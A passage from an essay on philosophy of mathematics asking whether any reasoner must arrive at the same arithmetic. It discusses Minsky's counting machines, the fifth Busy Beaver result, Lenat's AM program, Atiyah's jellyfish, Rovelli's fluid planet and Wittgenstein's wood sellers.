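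Three-signed numbers exist if a number may carry two signs at once, though Minsky concluded that they don't. Mathematicians call such a system the Eisenstein integers, and in it adding one unit of each sign gives 0. Minsky wanted a system that was "still like arithmetic", and whether this one qualifies depends on how closely it must resemble ordinary arithmetic.

### Endless chains

Minsky also writes that the A-machine is part of every process that can generate "an endless chain of different things", which is a more exact claim than the sparseness principle. It can be proved without searching through machines. Suppose a process starts with one item and repeatedly applies the same step, which always gives the same result for the same item. The chain of items must end, return to an earlier item and then repeat forever, or continue without repeats. In the last case, the starting item never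 comes back, so it isn't the successor of anything in the chain, and no two items have the same successor.

These are the two statements about successors in the weak theory. With the starting item as 0, the recursion equations then define addition, multiplication and exponentiation along the chain. Every endless chain without repeats is therefore a copy of the natural numbers, whether its items are peeps, pebbles or patterns on a tape. Leaving out 4 only renames the numbers, because the chain is still endless and has no repeats, but making 139 equal 145 causes the chain to repeat, which changes the results of arithmetic.

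This explains the rigidity that impressed Minsky, but it also shows that his argument depends on what a reasoner uses numbers for. A reasoner that wants an endless supply of different labels has no alternative to our numbers, but one that never deals with more than a hundred things could manage with a chain that repeats somewhere beyond that. Minsky comes close to admitting this when he writes that whether two ideas are similar "depends on what you want to use them for". He meant the principle to hold whatever a mind wants, but no one can apply it without first specifying a purpose.

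Minsky also applies it to the meanings of words. He thinks two people who seem to mean the same thing by "green" probably do, because a rival meaning would be far more complicated. Philosophers have made a similar appeal to simplicity against Saul Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes someone mean addition rather than a rule that differs from it only on large numbers.

### A survey of five-state machines

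A much larger survey of small machines now exists, although it had a different purpose. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the most steps a machine with a given number of states can take, starting on a tape of 0s, and still halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the answer for five states and two symbols as 47,176,870. An online collaboration whose contributors mostly had no academic post finished the proof in 2024 and checked it with Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

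The proof had to establish, for each of 181,385,789 machines, whether it ever halts. There are more than 16 trillion five-state rule tables, but most differ from others only in the names of the states or in rules that never come into use. The shares below come from the counts that Blanchard and colleagues report:

| Behaviour on a tape of 0s | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | 48,379,894 | 26.7% |
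| Runs forever in a loop that the loop-finding program detected | 126,994,099 | 70.0% |
| Runs forever, and needed another kind of proof | 6,011,796 | 3.3% |

About 14% of the loops return to exactly the same tape, state and head position. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to detect these loops by storing every such combination and stopping when one repeats. The other 86% repeat the same pattern further and further along the tape.

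These figures broadly match Minsky's report that some machines stopped and most went round in circles, but they don't give the exact share that count. If a counter must use place value, as the binary machine does, all the counters that run forever are in the last row and make up at most 3.3% of the list. That row also includes other kinds of machine and a few loops that the program missed. Nobody has yet sorted all the machines in it, which the 2025 paper suggests as "a beautiful project".

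If a tally is enough, as it seems to have been for Minsky, the share could be much higher. A machine that keeps writing 1s to the right is a moving loop, and moving loops make up about 60% of the list, though many of them leave patterns that are not tallies. The list also omits machines with no empty entry in their table, because they obviously never halt. The two-state binary counter is one of these, so a two-state list compiled the same way would omit it.

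The counters that people have identified use several numeral systems. Some count in base two or base three. Others use base 3/2, in which the columns stand for 1, 3/2, 9/4 and so on, so 20 means three. Still others use the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Every positive whole number can be written in exactly one way as a sum of Fibonacci numbers, no two of them neighbours in the sequence. For example, 17 is 13 + 3 + 1, so its Fibonacci numeral is 100101.

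One machine, called Skelet #10, runs two Fibonacci counters, one on each side of the tape. It would halt only if the counters got out of step, which never happens. It was one of thirteen machines that needed individual proofs. Five of the others run a pair of binary counters.

This variety supports Minsky's argument more than it weakens it. A binary counter and a Fibonacci counter have different rules and leave different marks, but both go from each number to its successor, so they use different numerals for the same numbers. Both also turned up in a list of all the machines of a certain size, without anyone designing them to count.

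Minsky's claim that every interesting machine did the same thing fails for machines with five states. The survey also found machines that draw fractals, machines whose tapes trace a double helix over time, and one that runs for more than 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. Minsky expected something like this, since he wrote that sparseness must fail at some point, where complicated things have many variations. But this means a search could find many things besides arithmetic, and Wolfram, who has also explored simple programs at length, doubts that numbers are inevitable.

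An observer also has to recognize the counting. Someone who didn't know about Fibonacci numerals would see only a shifting pattern on Skelet #10's tape. A tree adds one ring a year, which makes it a fair A-machine, but we wouldn't say it has the concept of number. Even if Minsky is right that A-machines must arise somewhere in a growing mind, one could run in an alien's brain, as it may in ours, without the alien ever being able to use it to answer a question.

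### From adding one to multiplying

An A-machine only adds 1. Minsky proved a theorem that helps show how much more a reasoner needs. It concerns a different type of counter, which stores a number and lets a program add 1, subtract 1 and test for 0. According to *minsky the theorist* (2016), an essay on his mathematical work, he showed that a machine with two such counters can compute anything a Turing machine can, while a machine with one cannot.

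Two counters are enough to work out 7^13. Put 1 in the first counter and 0 in the second. Each time the program subtracts 1 from the first, it adds 7 to the second. When the first reaches 0, the second holds 7. The counters then swap roles, and after the next pass the total is 49. After thirteen passes it is 96,889,010,407. This takes very little machinery, but the program has to subtract, test whether a counter is empty and keep two separate totals, and an A-machine does none of these. Minsky gives no evidence that a search would find this arrangement before a rival. The sparseness principle would also have to hold again for multiplication and for powers.

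Which process a search finds first also depends on the notation used. Busy Beaver researchers have used Turing machines that can't write and move in the same step, machines that move about on a plane, and the lambda calculus. In the lambda calculus, Church represented a number as an instruction to repeat an action that many times. Applying two to three means tripling twice, so the action happens 3^2, or nine, times. Raising a number to a power therefore only requires writing two numerals next to each other, whereas addition needs a longer expression. A search that started with the shortest expressions in this notation could find powers before sums.

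Someone defending Minsky can reply that a fixed set of instructions translates any of these formats into any other, so there is a limit to how much a process's complexity can differ between them. That limit matters for very complicated processes, but an A-machine needs only one rule. The translating instructions may be much longer than the machine itself, and changing formats could completely reorder the first few thousand processes. Brains and evolution also use neither tapes nor lambda expressions, and we don't know which format comes closest to the way they search.

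### AM and the primes

At the end of his essay, Minsky refers readers to a program that went well beyond adding 1. Douglas Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes this program, AM, which started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets. AM chose what to try next from a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it. In one hour it produced hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at unique factorisation, the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order.

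AM started without numbers. It had a test for whether two collections were equal, and it loosened the test until only the number of members mattered. This gave it the concept of cardinality. It later counted the divisors of numbers and looked at extreme cases, including numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.

AM reached multiplication and a theorem about it, which seems to make it better evidence than an A-machine, but Lenat had guided its search with 250 rules of thumb about which concepts were worth pursuing, whereas Minsky's search was blind. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, attributes AM's power to these rules and its main limitation to its inability to find powerful new ones for the fields it opened up. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered AM a success because it did something new, but a failure of method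 because nobody ran the follow-up studies that could have explained its successes and failures. We therefore don't know how many other sets of rules would have produced the same results. AM also began with sets of separate objects, so it always had something to count.

Minsky's argument is harder to make for primes than for counting, because a reasoner can do plenty of arithmetic without singling primes out. AM's search for extreme cases also led it to the opposite of primes, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. The first few are 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24 and 36. Traders who often divide goods into equal shares might care far more about these than about primes.

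The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in *META MATH!*, thinks that anyone can define a new concept but that only the beautiful and fertile ones survive. Primes meet that standard well, since every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes in exactly one way. This suggests a different route to agreement from Minsky's. Reasoners might keep the same concepts because they lead to so much else, rather than because a search finds them first. This route requires reasoners who explore mathematics far enough to see where a concept leads. Traders who never did so could still check that 23 × 89 is 2,047 without having a word for primes.

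## A mind in a world with nothing to count

Minsky's machines write on separate squares of tape, and Lenat's program started with sets of separate objects, so neither search is much evidence about a reasoner that never encounters separate things. Several writers have imagined such a reasoner, usually to argue that humans have numbers only because of the kind of world they live in.

### Atiyah's jellyfish

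The best-known example comes from *Creation v Discovery* (1995), a book review by the mathematician Michael Atiyah in Times Higher Education. The book was a set of conversations between the mathematician Alain Connes and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux. Connes, a Platonist, believes that whole numbers and circles exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. Atiyah found this view "extremely seductive" but asked whether anyone could defend it. He imagined that intelligence had arisen in "some vast solitary and isolated jellyfish" deep in the Pacific, rather than in humans. The jellyfish would sense motion, temperature and pressure in the surrounding water but never an individual object, so it would have nothing to count.

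Atiyah told the story again in *Did we invent number theory?*, a March 1997 interview, this time with "gigantic bits of protoplasm" floating in a sea. He said they would have notions of volume and pressure, but counting would not come naturally to them. This version is harder to defend because the bits of protoplasm could themselves be counted. The astrophysicist Mario Livio brought the jellyfish to a wider audience in *Why Math Works* (2011) and asked whether numbers would exist if there were nothing to count.

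Whether numbers would exist is a different question from whether the jellyfish would think of them. The economist Steven Landsburg made this objection in *Jellyfish Math* (The Big Questions, 2010). Earth would still have one moon, he wrote, and 1,729 would still be the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1^3 + 12^3 and 9^3 + 10^3). If a creature didn't know that 1 + 1 = 2, its ignorance wouldn't make the sum a human invention. One of his readers replied that things don't come with labels showing which collection they belong to. The moon is one of Earth's satellites but also one of the large bodies in the solar system, and somebody has to choose the grouping before there is anything to count.

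Landsburg is right that not knowing about something doesn't show that it doesn't exist, but his examples don't prove that numbers exist independently either. As with Yudkowsky's neutrinos, whether reasoners would agree about arithmetic doesn't depend on who is right, since neither side expects the jellyfish to count and get a different total. In the same review, Atiyah wrote that people create mathematical concepts but discover the connections between them. For example, someone who lays out fifteen objects in three rows of five can also see five columns of three, and so discover that 3 × 5 = 5 × 3.

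### Rovelli's fluid planet

In *Michelangelo's Stone* (2015), the physicist Carlo Rovelli gave the thought experiment a more detailed setting. He imagined an entirely fluid planet, similar to Jupiter, where the fluid's chemical composition and motion vary continuously from place to place. Complex structures develop there, as they do in real fluids, and eventually become conscious and able to do mathematics.

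Rovelli then removed the remaining things that such a mind might count. A thick atmosphere hides the stars. The planet rotates once per orbit, as our Moon does, so it has no days, and he stipulated that it has no years either. The intelligence is spread through the fluid, so it has no neighbours. He suspected that this last condition matters most, because humans may have learned to count by keeping track of the other individuals in their group.

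Rovelli expected this mind to develop geometry, real numbers (which measure continuous quantities and include fractions and numbers such as π) and differential equations, which describe how quantities change. It might never think of the natural numbers, but he suggested that it could reach them through quantum physics. Physicists count the particles in a quantum field using a "number operator", whose possible values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The fluid mind might therefore discover arithmetic only after it had worked out quantum field theory.

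Neither Atiyah nor Rovelli explained how such a mind would arise. Natural selection needs a population of individuals that reproduce, so a solitary mind would need some other origin. This makes such a mind less likely, but a possible one is enough to test whether every reasoner must have numbers.

### Selecting from all possible mathematics

Rovelli used the fluid mind in a wider argument against Platonism. If a world of mathematical truths exists independently of us, it can't contain only the theorems that humans have proved, since Platonists believe that tomorrow's theorems are already true. It should contain every theorem that follows from every consistent set of axioms, and most of these sets interest no one. Rovelli compared this world to the library imagined by the writer Jorge Luis Borges, which holds every possible book. With thirty characters and a limit of a million letters, there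 are about 30^1,000,000 books. They include *Moby-Dick* and every misprinted version of it, and the library is worthless until somebody selects a book.

Rovelli argued that if a Platonist kept only the interesting mathematics, this smaller mathematical world would no longer be independent of us, because what is interesting depends on who is interested. He gave two examples besides counting.

The first is Euclid's geometry of flat surfaces. Egypt is about 1,000 kilometres long and Earth's radius is about 6,000, so surveyors there could ignore the curvature of the ground. On a much smaller planet they would have needed the geometry of a sphere, where the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. For example, a triangle with one corner at the north pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles. This doesn't contradict Euclid, because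 his theorem is about flat triangles. Greek astronomers also studied spherical triangles, to describe the sky. So people with different practical problems can end up with the same geometry.

Rovelli's other example is linear algebra, which includes the rules for multiplying matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. Humans did mathematics for millennia without it. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, who had never learned how to multiply matrices, made up the rule while trying to explain the behaviour of atoms. His colleague Max Born then recognised it as the one mathematicians already used. Humans did not have to take up matrices when they did, but Heisenberg and the mathematicians arrived at the same multiplication rule even though they had different reasons for needing one.

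Rovelli accepted that results don't vary with the person who works them out. He wrote that mathematical theorems are "solid, of course", and that only the choice of interesting ones is "highly subjective". A Platonist can also answer his main argument by accepting the enormous library and saying that humans have read very little of it. The library can exist even if most of it is dull, and it includes results that few people would select, such as the value of 7^13.

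Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, provides some evidence on how much the selection varies among humans. The study examined three ways in which people single out theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Contributors mark some as main results, curators put some on lists such as "100 theorems", and the mathematical community names some. Gangloff predicted each selection from features such as the length of the statement and of the proof. Using a single set of weights for all three selections kept between 91% and 99% of the above-chance predictive power of weights fitted to each selection separately.

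So mathematicians' tastes differ less than "highly subjective" suggests. But Gangloff warns that people from one culture may have learned to value the same things, and Rovelli was mainly concerned with what humans have in common. Language models don't provide an independent test either, because they learn from human writing. Even so, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) found in *A Matter of Interest* that although many models broadly agreed with people about which mathematics problems were interesting, they mostly failed to reproduce the spread of human ratings and agreed only weakly with people's reasons.

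### Grouping things as the same kind

Wolfram traces numbers to the observer rather than the surroundings. To count, someone must treat several things as being of the same kind, then apply the same operation to each in turn. Wolfram calls this operation *s*, and for ordinary whole numbers it is the successor. Even though his dogs are separate animals, a hunter who knows each one by name and character has no reason to count them and may never think of them as "five dogs".

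According to Wolfram, countable things also need some permanence and some independence from one another. A table has both, but a gust of wind has very little of either. He thinks that the most basic level of physics may contain no such things, and that numbers appear because observers like us pick out the parts of the world regular enough to predict.

A capable system might do without numbers. Wolfram contrasts trains that leave every fifteen minutes with a computer network that has everyone's destination and sends vehicles accordingly. People need the timetable because it is simple enough to understand, but the network doesn't. The network could even fill seats without counting them, by assigning each passenger to a particular free seat and refusing anyone left over. This compares two collections without finding the size of either. An engineer could describe the process with numbers, although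 the network would never have used a total.

Wolfram concedes that aliens who arrive by starship probably see the universe fairly similarly to us, which may make numbers inevitable for them too. His strongest candidates for minds without numbers are therefore the ones we are least likely to meet.

### Whole numbers in a continuous medium

Whole numbers still arise on Rovelli's planet, even though it has no solid objects. He rightly said that the number of waves in a lake has no definite answer. But a wave that runs all the way round a planet has to join up with itself, so a steady pattern has a whole number of crests. For example, the jet stream around Saturn's north pole bends into a hexagon. A standing wave on a string also has a definite number of nodes, the points that stay still while the rest moves.

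Whirlpools provide another example. In a flat layer of fluid, an arrow at each point can show which way the fluid is moving. If you go once anticlockwise around a closed loop on which the fluid never stands still, the arrow ends up pointing the way it did at the start, so it must have made a whole number of complete turns. This number is called the winding number of the flow around the loop. It is 1 around the centre of a whirlpool, 0 if the loop contains no still point, and −1 around a still point where two streams meet head-on and part sideways. The winding number of a large loop is the sum of the winding numbers of the still points inside it.

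This gives a reliable sum even where ordinary counting seems to fail. Two whirlpools that spin the same way can merge, which looks like 1 + 1 = 1. But there is a still point between them at the start, and it disappears in the merger:

```
Before:  first whirlpool + second whirlpool + still point between them
              1          +        1         −          1               = 1
After:   one whirlpool                                                 = 1
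```

The total can't change gradually from 1 to 2, because there is no whole number in between. It stays the same as long as the fluid keeps moving everywhere on the loop.

Wolfram himself compares countable particles to vortices in a fluid, which owe some of their permanence to this sort of property. A fluid mind that wanted to predict storms could therefore have good reason to notice whole numbers. But it could also follow the pressure and speed at each point without ever working out a winding number, so it might never count, even though these examples show that its world contains something to count.

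The mind's own mathematics might also leave out whole numbers. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that one procedure can settle every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons of size and the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". No procedure can do the same for the whole numbers. If the real-number language could express "*x* is a whole number", Tarski's procedure would settle every such statement about whole numbers too, which is impossible. The mind could therefore have a large body of geometry and no way within it to separate the whole numbers from the other real numbers.

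This changes once the mind can describe waves. The sine function describes the simplest vibration, and sin(π*x*) is 0 exactly when *x* is a whole number. If the mind adds this function to its language, it can define the whole numbers as the points where a wave crosses zero. Rovelli allowed his fluid mind differential equations, and the sine function solves one of the simplest. His mind could therefore define whole numbers long before it reached quantum field theory, though it might still see them only as evenly spaced points on a wave.

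### Countable states and the concept of number

A critic of Atiyah points out in the University of Otago's *Atiyah's Jellyfish* that a real jellyfish swims by pulsing, so a thinking jellyfish could count its own pulses. One of Landsburg's readers started with only the jellyfish itself, counting the animal as one thing, the set containing it as a second, the set containing that set as a third, and so on without end. This works only if the jellyfish already thinks of itself as a thing and can repeat the step of forming a set, which is nearly the ability in question.

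The pulsations are more convincing, but a creature can pulse without counting. Human hearts beat about a hundred thousand times a day, and hardly anyone counts the beats. To have the concept of number, the jellyfish would have to treat the pulses as repeats of the same thing and keep track of how many there had been. It would also have to recognise that five pulses have something in common with five of anything else. A jellyfish that only felt tired after many pulses would meet none of these conditions.

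A fluid can even carry out a calculation without having the concept. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) describes a flow that can simulate any Turing machine. The fluid is ideal, meaning it has no internal friction, and it moves in a curved three-dimensional space. The flow never changes, but a speck drifting in it follows a path that matches the machine's steps. *Towards a Fluid computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) also describes such a flow in ordinary space, but it would need infinite energy and so could not exist.

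In principle, a speck in the first flow could go through every step of calculating 7^13, but only someone who knew which positions stood for which symbols could read the result. Like the tree with its annual rings, the flow has states that can be counted but no concept of number.

A mind that does mathematics can find things to count in its own work, even if there are none in its world. If it uses symbols, it must recognise the same symbol when it appears again, and if it proves things in steps, one step comes after another. Counting is also hard to avoid in the subjects Rovelli chose, since triangles have three sides and many differential equations involve a rate of change of a rate of change, which means doing the same operation twice. The mind could have used the successor operation for ages without studying it, just as people speak grammatically without knowing any grammar.

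A defender of Rovelli could reply that the mind might not use symbols or steps. Analogue computers solve differential equations with smoothly varying voltages, and a fluid mind might think similarly. This seems possible, but such a mind would have difficulty with long arguments. Small errors build up with each copy of a continuous signal, whereas a reader can restore a slightly smudged symbol exactly. A mind that wanted to check a long proof would therefore have good reason to invent separate symbols, and would then have something to count.

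### Explaining 7^13 to the fluid mind

Even if the fluid mind never made this step, it wouldn't contradict us about 7^13. The real numbers obey the same equations for addition and multiplication as the natural numbers, and adding 1 repeatedly to 0 never leads back to an earlier number. If the mind reasons consistently about real numbers and multiplies thirteen sevens together, it must get 96,889,010,407, even if it has no word for "whole".

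The fluid mind might even reach 7^13 by measuring a cloud of gas whose volume grows smoothly and becomes seven times as large in every unit of time. After thirteen units, the cloud would be 7^13 times its original size. To the fluid mind, thirteen would be just another length of time, no more special than six and a half, when the cloud is about 311,270 times its original size. The measurement would be only approximate, since getting the last digit right would take an accuracy of about one part in a hundred billion. The method works for volumes, which add when the mind joins two bodies of gas, but not for temperatures, which don't.

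The mind would have no reason to ask for the exact value. A human who wanted to discuss it would first have to explain counting, and could begin as Freudenthal did, with short pulses, or "peeps". The fluid mind might notice only that five peeps carry more energy than three. But if it learned to treat each peep as a repeat of the last, the lesson would have given it separate things to count. The teacher could then introduce the successor as "one more peep", and after that the recursion equations.

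The mind might object that two clouds can merge into one. The teacher would answer that addition is about things that stay separate, and the mind could accept this as a rule even if nothing on its planet obeyed it. It would then be in the same position as any other reasoner that uses the equations. The critic in the University of Otago's reply to Atiyah argues that a culture's interest in counting depends on its circumstances, but the truth of 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 5 × 5 does not.

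Recognising the agreement would be harder. In *On Math, Matter and Mind* (2005), the physicists Hut, Alford and Tegmark, who disagree about the nature of mathematics, discuss a similar problem. Tegmark compares mathematics to a street map on which every explorer will eventually find the main squares, even if fashion decides which side streets they visit. Alford replies that humans would decide which alien activities to call mathematics, so they might pick out whatever looked like their own. He imagines "inscrutable aliens" whose engineering works well but seems to rest on rules of thumb, with nothing that humans could identify as mathematics.

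The fluid mind could easily be one of these. If a human sent it the pulses for 7 × 7 and got no reply, she wouldn't know whether it had failed to notice separate pulses, had never thought of multiplying, or had worked out 49 and seen no reason to answer.

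## Traders and herders who measure something else

Unlike the fluid mind, timber traders have things to count, but they can still seem to reject our sums if they care about a different quantity. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined such traders in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a collection of his later notes first published in 1956, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*. They pile timber in heaps of varying height and charge in proportion to the area of ground each heap covers. When someone asks why, they reply that of course a person who buys more timber must pay more.

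### The same beams, stacked and spread

Suppose the sellers have 24 beams, each 2 metres long and 25 centimetres wide and deep, and charge 10 coins per square metre of ground covered. Stacked in six layers of four, the beams cover 2 square metres and cost 20 coins. Laid side by side in a single layer, they cover 12 square metres and cost 120 coins.

Wittgenstein wondered how to show these people that buying a wider heap doesn't get them more wood. He would take a heap they considered small and spread out its logs until it became a "big" one. This might convince them, in which case they had only overlooked something. But they might reply, "Yes, now it's a lot of wood and costs more." In that case, he concluded, they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and they have a different system of payment.

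Nobody in this story has added wrongly. To charge in proportion to area, the sellers need something that works like multiplication, and a clerk who asked 130 coins for 12 square metres would be wrong by their own standards. What looks odd is the quantity they have chosen. Here is what happens when they combine two of the stacked heaps:

| | One heap | Two heaps side by side | One heap on top of the other |
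|---|---|---|---|
| Beams | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Volume of wood | 3 m³ | 6 m³ | 6 m³ |
| Ground covered | 2 m² | 4 m² | 2 m² |
| Height | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 3 m |
| Price | 20 coins | 40 coins | 20 coins |

A quantity is additive, for a given way of combining things, if its value for the whole is the sum of its values for the parts. The number of beams and the volume of wood are additive whether heaps are placed side by side or stacked. Ground covered is additive only when the heaps are side by side, and height only when they are stacked. If a seller who prices timber by the ground it covers said that 20 coins' worth and 20 coins' worth make 20 coins' worth, the seller would be describing what happens when people stack timber, which doesn't contradict 20 + 20 = 40.

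If the sellers also buy at these prices, a visitor could buy a stacked heap for 20 coins, spread it out and sell it back for 120. The sellers might not mind, but if they did, they would need ordinary subtraction to work out that they had lost 100 coins.

### Two sheep in one field

People have argued online about a similar puzzle. If one sheep joins another in a field, there are two sheep and also a relationship between them, so perhaps the right total is two sheep plus an interaction. Whether the interaction matters depends on what someone wants from the sheep.

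A hunter who gets 20 kilograms of meat from each of two sheep gets 40 in total. A breeder may value a ewe and a ram at 100 coins each when they live apart, but at 290 together, because she expects lambs worth 90. Two rams are worth 200 to her, or less if they fight.

A computer that stores descriptions of sheep gives a third result. Suppose a full description takes 1,000 bits (answers to yes-or-no questions), and 900 of them are the same for every sheep. The computer needs to store those 900 only once, so two sheep take 900 + 100 + 100 = 1,100 bits, plus perhaps 20 more to record where one stands relative to the other. Two sheep would take more than twice as many bits as one only if they had almost nothing in common and their separate descriptions left out their positions. Some people in the debate were therefore wrong to claim that the relationship between the sheep must push the total above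 double.

Neither the breeder's total nor the computer's is an exception to 1 + 1 = 2. The breeder's total of 290 is 100 + 100 + 90, and she can work out the 90 only by subtracting the ordinary sum, 200, from 290. The computer's total of 1,120 bits is 1,000 + 1,000 − 900 + 20.

A stranger herder might never separate the sheep from their interactions and might treat joining flocks as her most basic operation. Say that she scores one point for each sheep and one for each pair of sheep. A single sheep then scores 1, two sheep score 3 (two sheep and one pair), three score 6, four score 10 and five score 15. She would sincerely tell us that 1 and 1 make 3, and that 3 and 6 make 15. Her scores follow a rule:

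```
Score of n sheep:        T(n) = n + n × (n − 1)/2
Joining two flocks:      T(a + b) = T(a) + T(b) + a × b
Two sheep and three:     15 = 3 + 6 + 2 × 3
```

The last term counts the new pairs formed when every sheep in one flock is paired with every sheep in the other. Each score corresponds to exactly one flock size, so her scores work as numerals. Her 3 stands for two and her 6 for three, so "1 and 1 make 3" translates as 1 + 1 = 2. Like the people in Minsky's example who skip the number 4 when they count, she uses different signs for the same numbers we use.

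The translation fails if the points for a pair depend on which sheep are in it, because flocks of different sizes could then have the same score. But the herder would then be appraising flocks, as a judge at an agricultural show does, so her totals wouldn't contradict a count.

### A herder with no use for cardinality

Cardinality, the number of members in a collection, remains additive in all these examples. If two collections have no members in common, the cardinality of the combined collection is the sum of the two. If they overlap, it is the sum minus the number of shared members. The sheep's value and how well they get along do not affect these totals.

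The herder could reply that she has no use for cardinality. She might swap one flock for another by judging the wool and the health of the animals, and know each sheep individually, as Wolfram's hunter knows his dogs. Like the fluid mind, she would then have no answer to 1 + 1, so she would not be disagreeing with ours.

But she would find it hard to avoid counting for long. Once she states a price in coins, she has coins to count, and the number of coins in two separate purses is the sum of the numbers in each, even if the value of two sheep isn't the sum of their separate values. She could avoid counting only by trading by eye or by weighing one heap of wool against another on a balance.

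### Drops, hills and clouds

Two raindrops that meet on a window merge into one, so the number of drops isn't additive, but the volume of water is. With some liquids, even volume isn't additive. If you mix 50 millilitres of water with 50 millilitres of pure alcohol, you get only about 96 millilitres, although the weights still add up.

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege used liquids to argue against John Stuart Mill's view that sums are generalisations from experience. Pouring two measures of liquid into five usually gives seven measures. Frege called this an application of 5 + 2 = 7 rather than its meaning, since the volumes don't add up this way if a chemical reaction changes them. A chemist who mixes 50 millilitres of alcohol with 50 of water and gets 96 learns something about how the liquids mix, and still believes that 50 + 50 = 100.

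Surveyors have to decide what counts as one hill before they can add hills, because a ridge with two summits could be one hill or two. Suppose one surveyor counts a summit as a separate hill if the ground drops at least 30 metres before rising to the next, and finds seven hills in the north of a region and five in the south. Another requires a drop of 100 metres and finds four and three. Their totals are twelve and seven, and both have added correctly. If a hill straddles the line between north and south and the first surveyor has counted it in both halves, the region has only eleven hills by the 30-metre rule, but that mistake is also in counting the hills rather than in adding.

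Clouds are harder to count, because their edges fade gradually and any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A forecaster could count a doubtful cloud as half a cloud, but would still add the halves by the usual rules. Vague boundaries therefore affect which numbers people add, or whether they can find any to add, but not what those numbers add up to.

A reasoner might also leave the numbers themselves vague. The philosopher Van Bendegem (2005), in *Can there be an alternative mathematics, really?*, proposes a mathematics with notions such as "small", "large" and "few". A few sheep and a few more might still be a few, but after enough additions the flock is no longer small, so "few plus few" has no single answer. This doesn't conflict with 3 + 4 = 7, which is about particular numbers. A mathematician limited to these vague terms could say only that 7^13 is large, which is also true in our arithmetic.

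### Frege's "madness" and Wittgenstein's reply

So far, every apparent conflict has come from a different quantity, numeral or way of grouping things. In the preface to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege considered the more radical possibility of beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours. His opponents held that the laws of logic describe how human minds work, much as the laws of motion describe how planets move, so they could say only that those laws hold for those beings and ours for us. Frege would say that "we have here a hitherto unknown type of madness", in the translation quoted in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991). He also insisted on asking which side was right, since something can be true even if everybody takes it to be false.

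David Cerbone, in a chapter of *The New Wittgenstein* (Crary and Read, 2000), finds two views of logic in this preface. On the first, logical laws state how people ought to think, so beings who break them are possible but always wrong. On the second, disagreement needs a shared subject and a shared notion of contradiction, so beings who rejected logic altogether could not disagree with us. This view appears in Frege's remark about the moon. If each person used "moon" for a private idea, much as we say "ouch" to express our own pain, two people who argued about the moon would have nothing in common to argue about.

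Conant turns this into a dilemma for Frege's opponents. If they claim the beings' judgments conflict with ours, they already rely on the ordinary idea of contradiction. If they give up that idea, they have described only a difference in noises, like the moos of two cows, and have no reason to call the noises thoughts. Conant reads the preface as working towards the second view, whereas Cerbone thinks Frege never gave up the first.

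Wittgenstein's reply to Frege comes just after the wood sellers. He complained that Frege "never said what this 'insanity' would really be like". The wood sellers are an attempt to provide the details, and the more details we have, the less clear it is that anyone is insane. To show this, Cerbone imagines that the sellers call a wide heap "plonk wood", describe a heap that someone has just spread out as "now plonk wood", and hand over more silver for it. They also say "plonk silver" when they ask for more silver. "More valuable" is a better translation of "plonk" than "more", which a translator might try first. Perhaps the sellers like the look of wide heaps, or have religious beliefs about them. Cerbone argues that until we know what they do with the wood, we can't say that they measure its quantity badly, because we can't yet say that they measure it at all.

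A defender of Frege could ask how the sellers use "plonk" for other goods. If they applied it to sheep, water and silver exactly as we apply "more", and differed from us only about timber, we would have good reason to say that they meant "more" and were wrong about timber. Jean Piaget found that young children do make this mistake, often saying that a row of counters contains more after an adult spreads it out. The philosopher Stanley Cavell suggested reading the wood sellers as if they were children, but Cerbone points out that we know children are trying to learn our words, and we expect them to succeed. The wood sellers are a separate community, and nobody has told us that they are trying to say what we say.

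### Stroud on the rest of the wood sellers' lives

Barry Stroud's paper "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965) has shaped much of the later discussion of the wood sellers. In *Anthropological Science Fiction and Logical Necessity*, Canfield calls it one of the most illuminating treatments of why someone who plots *y* = *x*² and takes *x* as 2 *must* get 4 for *y*. As Riegelnik explains in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Stroud reads Wittgenstein as avoiding both Frege's Platonism, on which the sellers must be insane, and a type of conventionalism, on which they simply have another way of counting and calculating that we could have adopted instead.

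Stroud argues against the second position that the sellers seem intelligible only while we know very little about them. They become harder to understand as we apply our own idea of quantity to more of their lives. If they mean "more wood", a board one inch thick and six inches wide must gain wood when someone turns it from its edge onto its flat side. A man could lift as much wood as he was able to, drop it, and find that he had just lifted more than he could lift. A house could contain less wood than one half its size built to the same plan. We also don't know how the sellers connect quantity with weight, or whether they think they shrink when they stand on one foot.

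This is a strong argument against anyone who offers the sellers as a worked-out alternative to our arithmetic. It is weaker against the interpretation that they merely price wood by area, because then none of the odd consequences follow. A builder in their town could buy wood by area and build by volume, and would soon learn to prefer tall heaps. The argument also doesn't prove that nobody could live as the sellers do. Some readers think Wittgenstein wanted the example to show how much our concepts depend on our nature and habits, and that creatures with other habits might have different concepts.

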